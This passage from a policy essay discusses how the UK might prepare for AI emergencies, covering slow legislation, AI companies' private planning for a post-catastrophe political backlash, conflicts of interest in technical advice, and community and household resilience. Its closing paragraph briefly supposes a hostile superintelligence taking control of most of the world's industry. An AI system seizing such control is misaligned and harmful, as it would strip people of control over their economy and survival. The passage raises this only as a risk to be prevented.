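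Legislation is usually much slower before a disaster. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has been in development for more than five years, and that the Lords committee thought it would still fall short of the necessary standards. The government has also asked for views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act (UK Government, 2026), so any changes to the main emergency law are probably some way off.

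A new law would only partly answer the premise about private control because, like the existing powers, it would not apply abroad. It also can't create expertise. Six days would be too long in many AI emergencies, and if Parliament acts only after a disaster, the law will help only with later ones.

#### The companies' own plans

Curi reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyber attack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even electricity and water. They expected the Democrats, with more power after the midterm elections, to try to shut AI down quickly. They also expected this to be difficult, because so much of the economy depends on the industry and anyone can download capable models.

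The article relies heavily on unnamed industry sources, so it's hard to tell how many executives are involved or how advanced the plans are. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI confirmed only that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which it said "are not treated as inevitable". Many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Their view deserves some weight because they see unreleased models, but the article doesn't give their number or define a major event.

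If the report is right, the companies' planning is mainly political. Curi writes that it concentrates on educating members of Congress, and that executives hope to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a catastrophe. Explaining a technology to legislators is legitimate, and many of them would benefit from it. But during the emergency, ministers and officials would depend on the same companies for technical advice, and the companies would have a great deal to lose from what they advised.

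After an attack, a minister might ask whether the fault was limited to one AI model or shared by every similar model. The first answer would hurt one company, while the second might close the industry for months. The companies might answer honestly, but the minister would need someone independent to check. Governments could also draft laws beforehand, so that they don't have to choose between a company's draft and none.

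### Firms, councils and households

Jackson assumes that some damaging AI accidents will happen whatever governments do, and concludes that countries should get better at absorbing them. Individuals, companies, local authorities and national governments can all contribute, as they did in civil defence and in preparing for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The argument that ministers act too slowly applies only partly to this approach, because households can store drinking water and a torch without waiting for a ministerial decision.

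He also argues that resilience would make a country more competitive. What matters over time, in his view, is the benefit a country gets from AI after subtracting the cost of accidents. As an invented example, suppose one country adopts advanced AI immediately and gains £100 billion a year, but loses £40 billion a year to accidents. Another starts three years later, gains the same £100 billion a year, and loses only £20 billion. After *t* years:

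first country's total = 60*t*

second country's total = 80(*t* − 3)

The second country overtakes the first after 12 years. This comparison may persuade a finance minister who finds warnings about catastrophe too vague to justify spending. But a country that adopts AI first might use its lead to become better at managing accidents or to gain a lasting advantage, which would weaken the argument.

The public is often willing to help. During the pandemic, 500,000 people volunteered to support the NHS within 24 hours of the government's request, and more than 750,000 had signed up by early April 2020. They delivered medicines, drove patients to appointments and phoned isolated people. The same volunteers could check on elderly neighbours during a cyber attack on the power grid, but few would have the skills to repair a substation.

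Officials can make such help easier or harder to use. Harris told the peers about small community groups that can't get public liability insurance because they aren't legally incorporated, which prevents them from doing some of the work an emergency would require. He suggested that the government work with insurers on a suitable product. He also complained that officials prefer a single point of contact, which neither businesses nor charities can offer. These problems are much easier to solve than controlling superintelligence.

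Households are also unequally able to prepare. A family with a spare room and some savings can store food for a fortnight, while a poorer family may struggle to store enough for a weekend. The Lords committee recommends databases that would help responders find vulnerable people. An attacker might want to use or disable those databases, so councils would need a secure copy they could use offline.

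Companies can do more than households about the cause of an AI emergency, because they decide which AI agents to connect to their systems and what the agents may do. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. A water company that keeps an agent away from its pumps, or trains staff to run them by hand, doesn't have to rely on a government being able to stop the agent.

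Local preparations like these reduce the harm from most of the accidents Jackson has in mind, which he considers much less severe than a national catastrophe. They would help much less in the disasters that worry Yampolskiy. If a hostile superintelligence controlled most of the world's industry, stored food might sustain a household for only a fortnight. Prevention offers the best chance of dealing with that danger, and governments can still do a lot to prevent it while AI systems are weaker.
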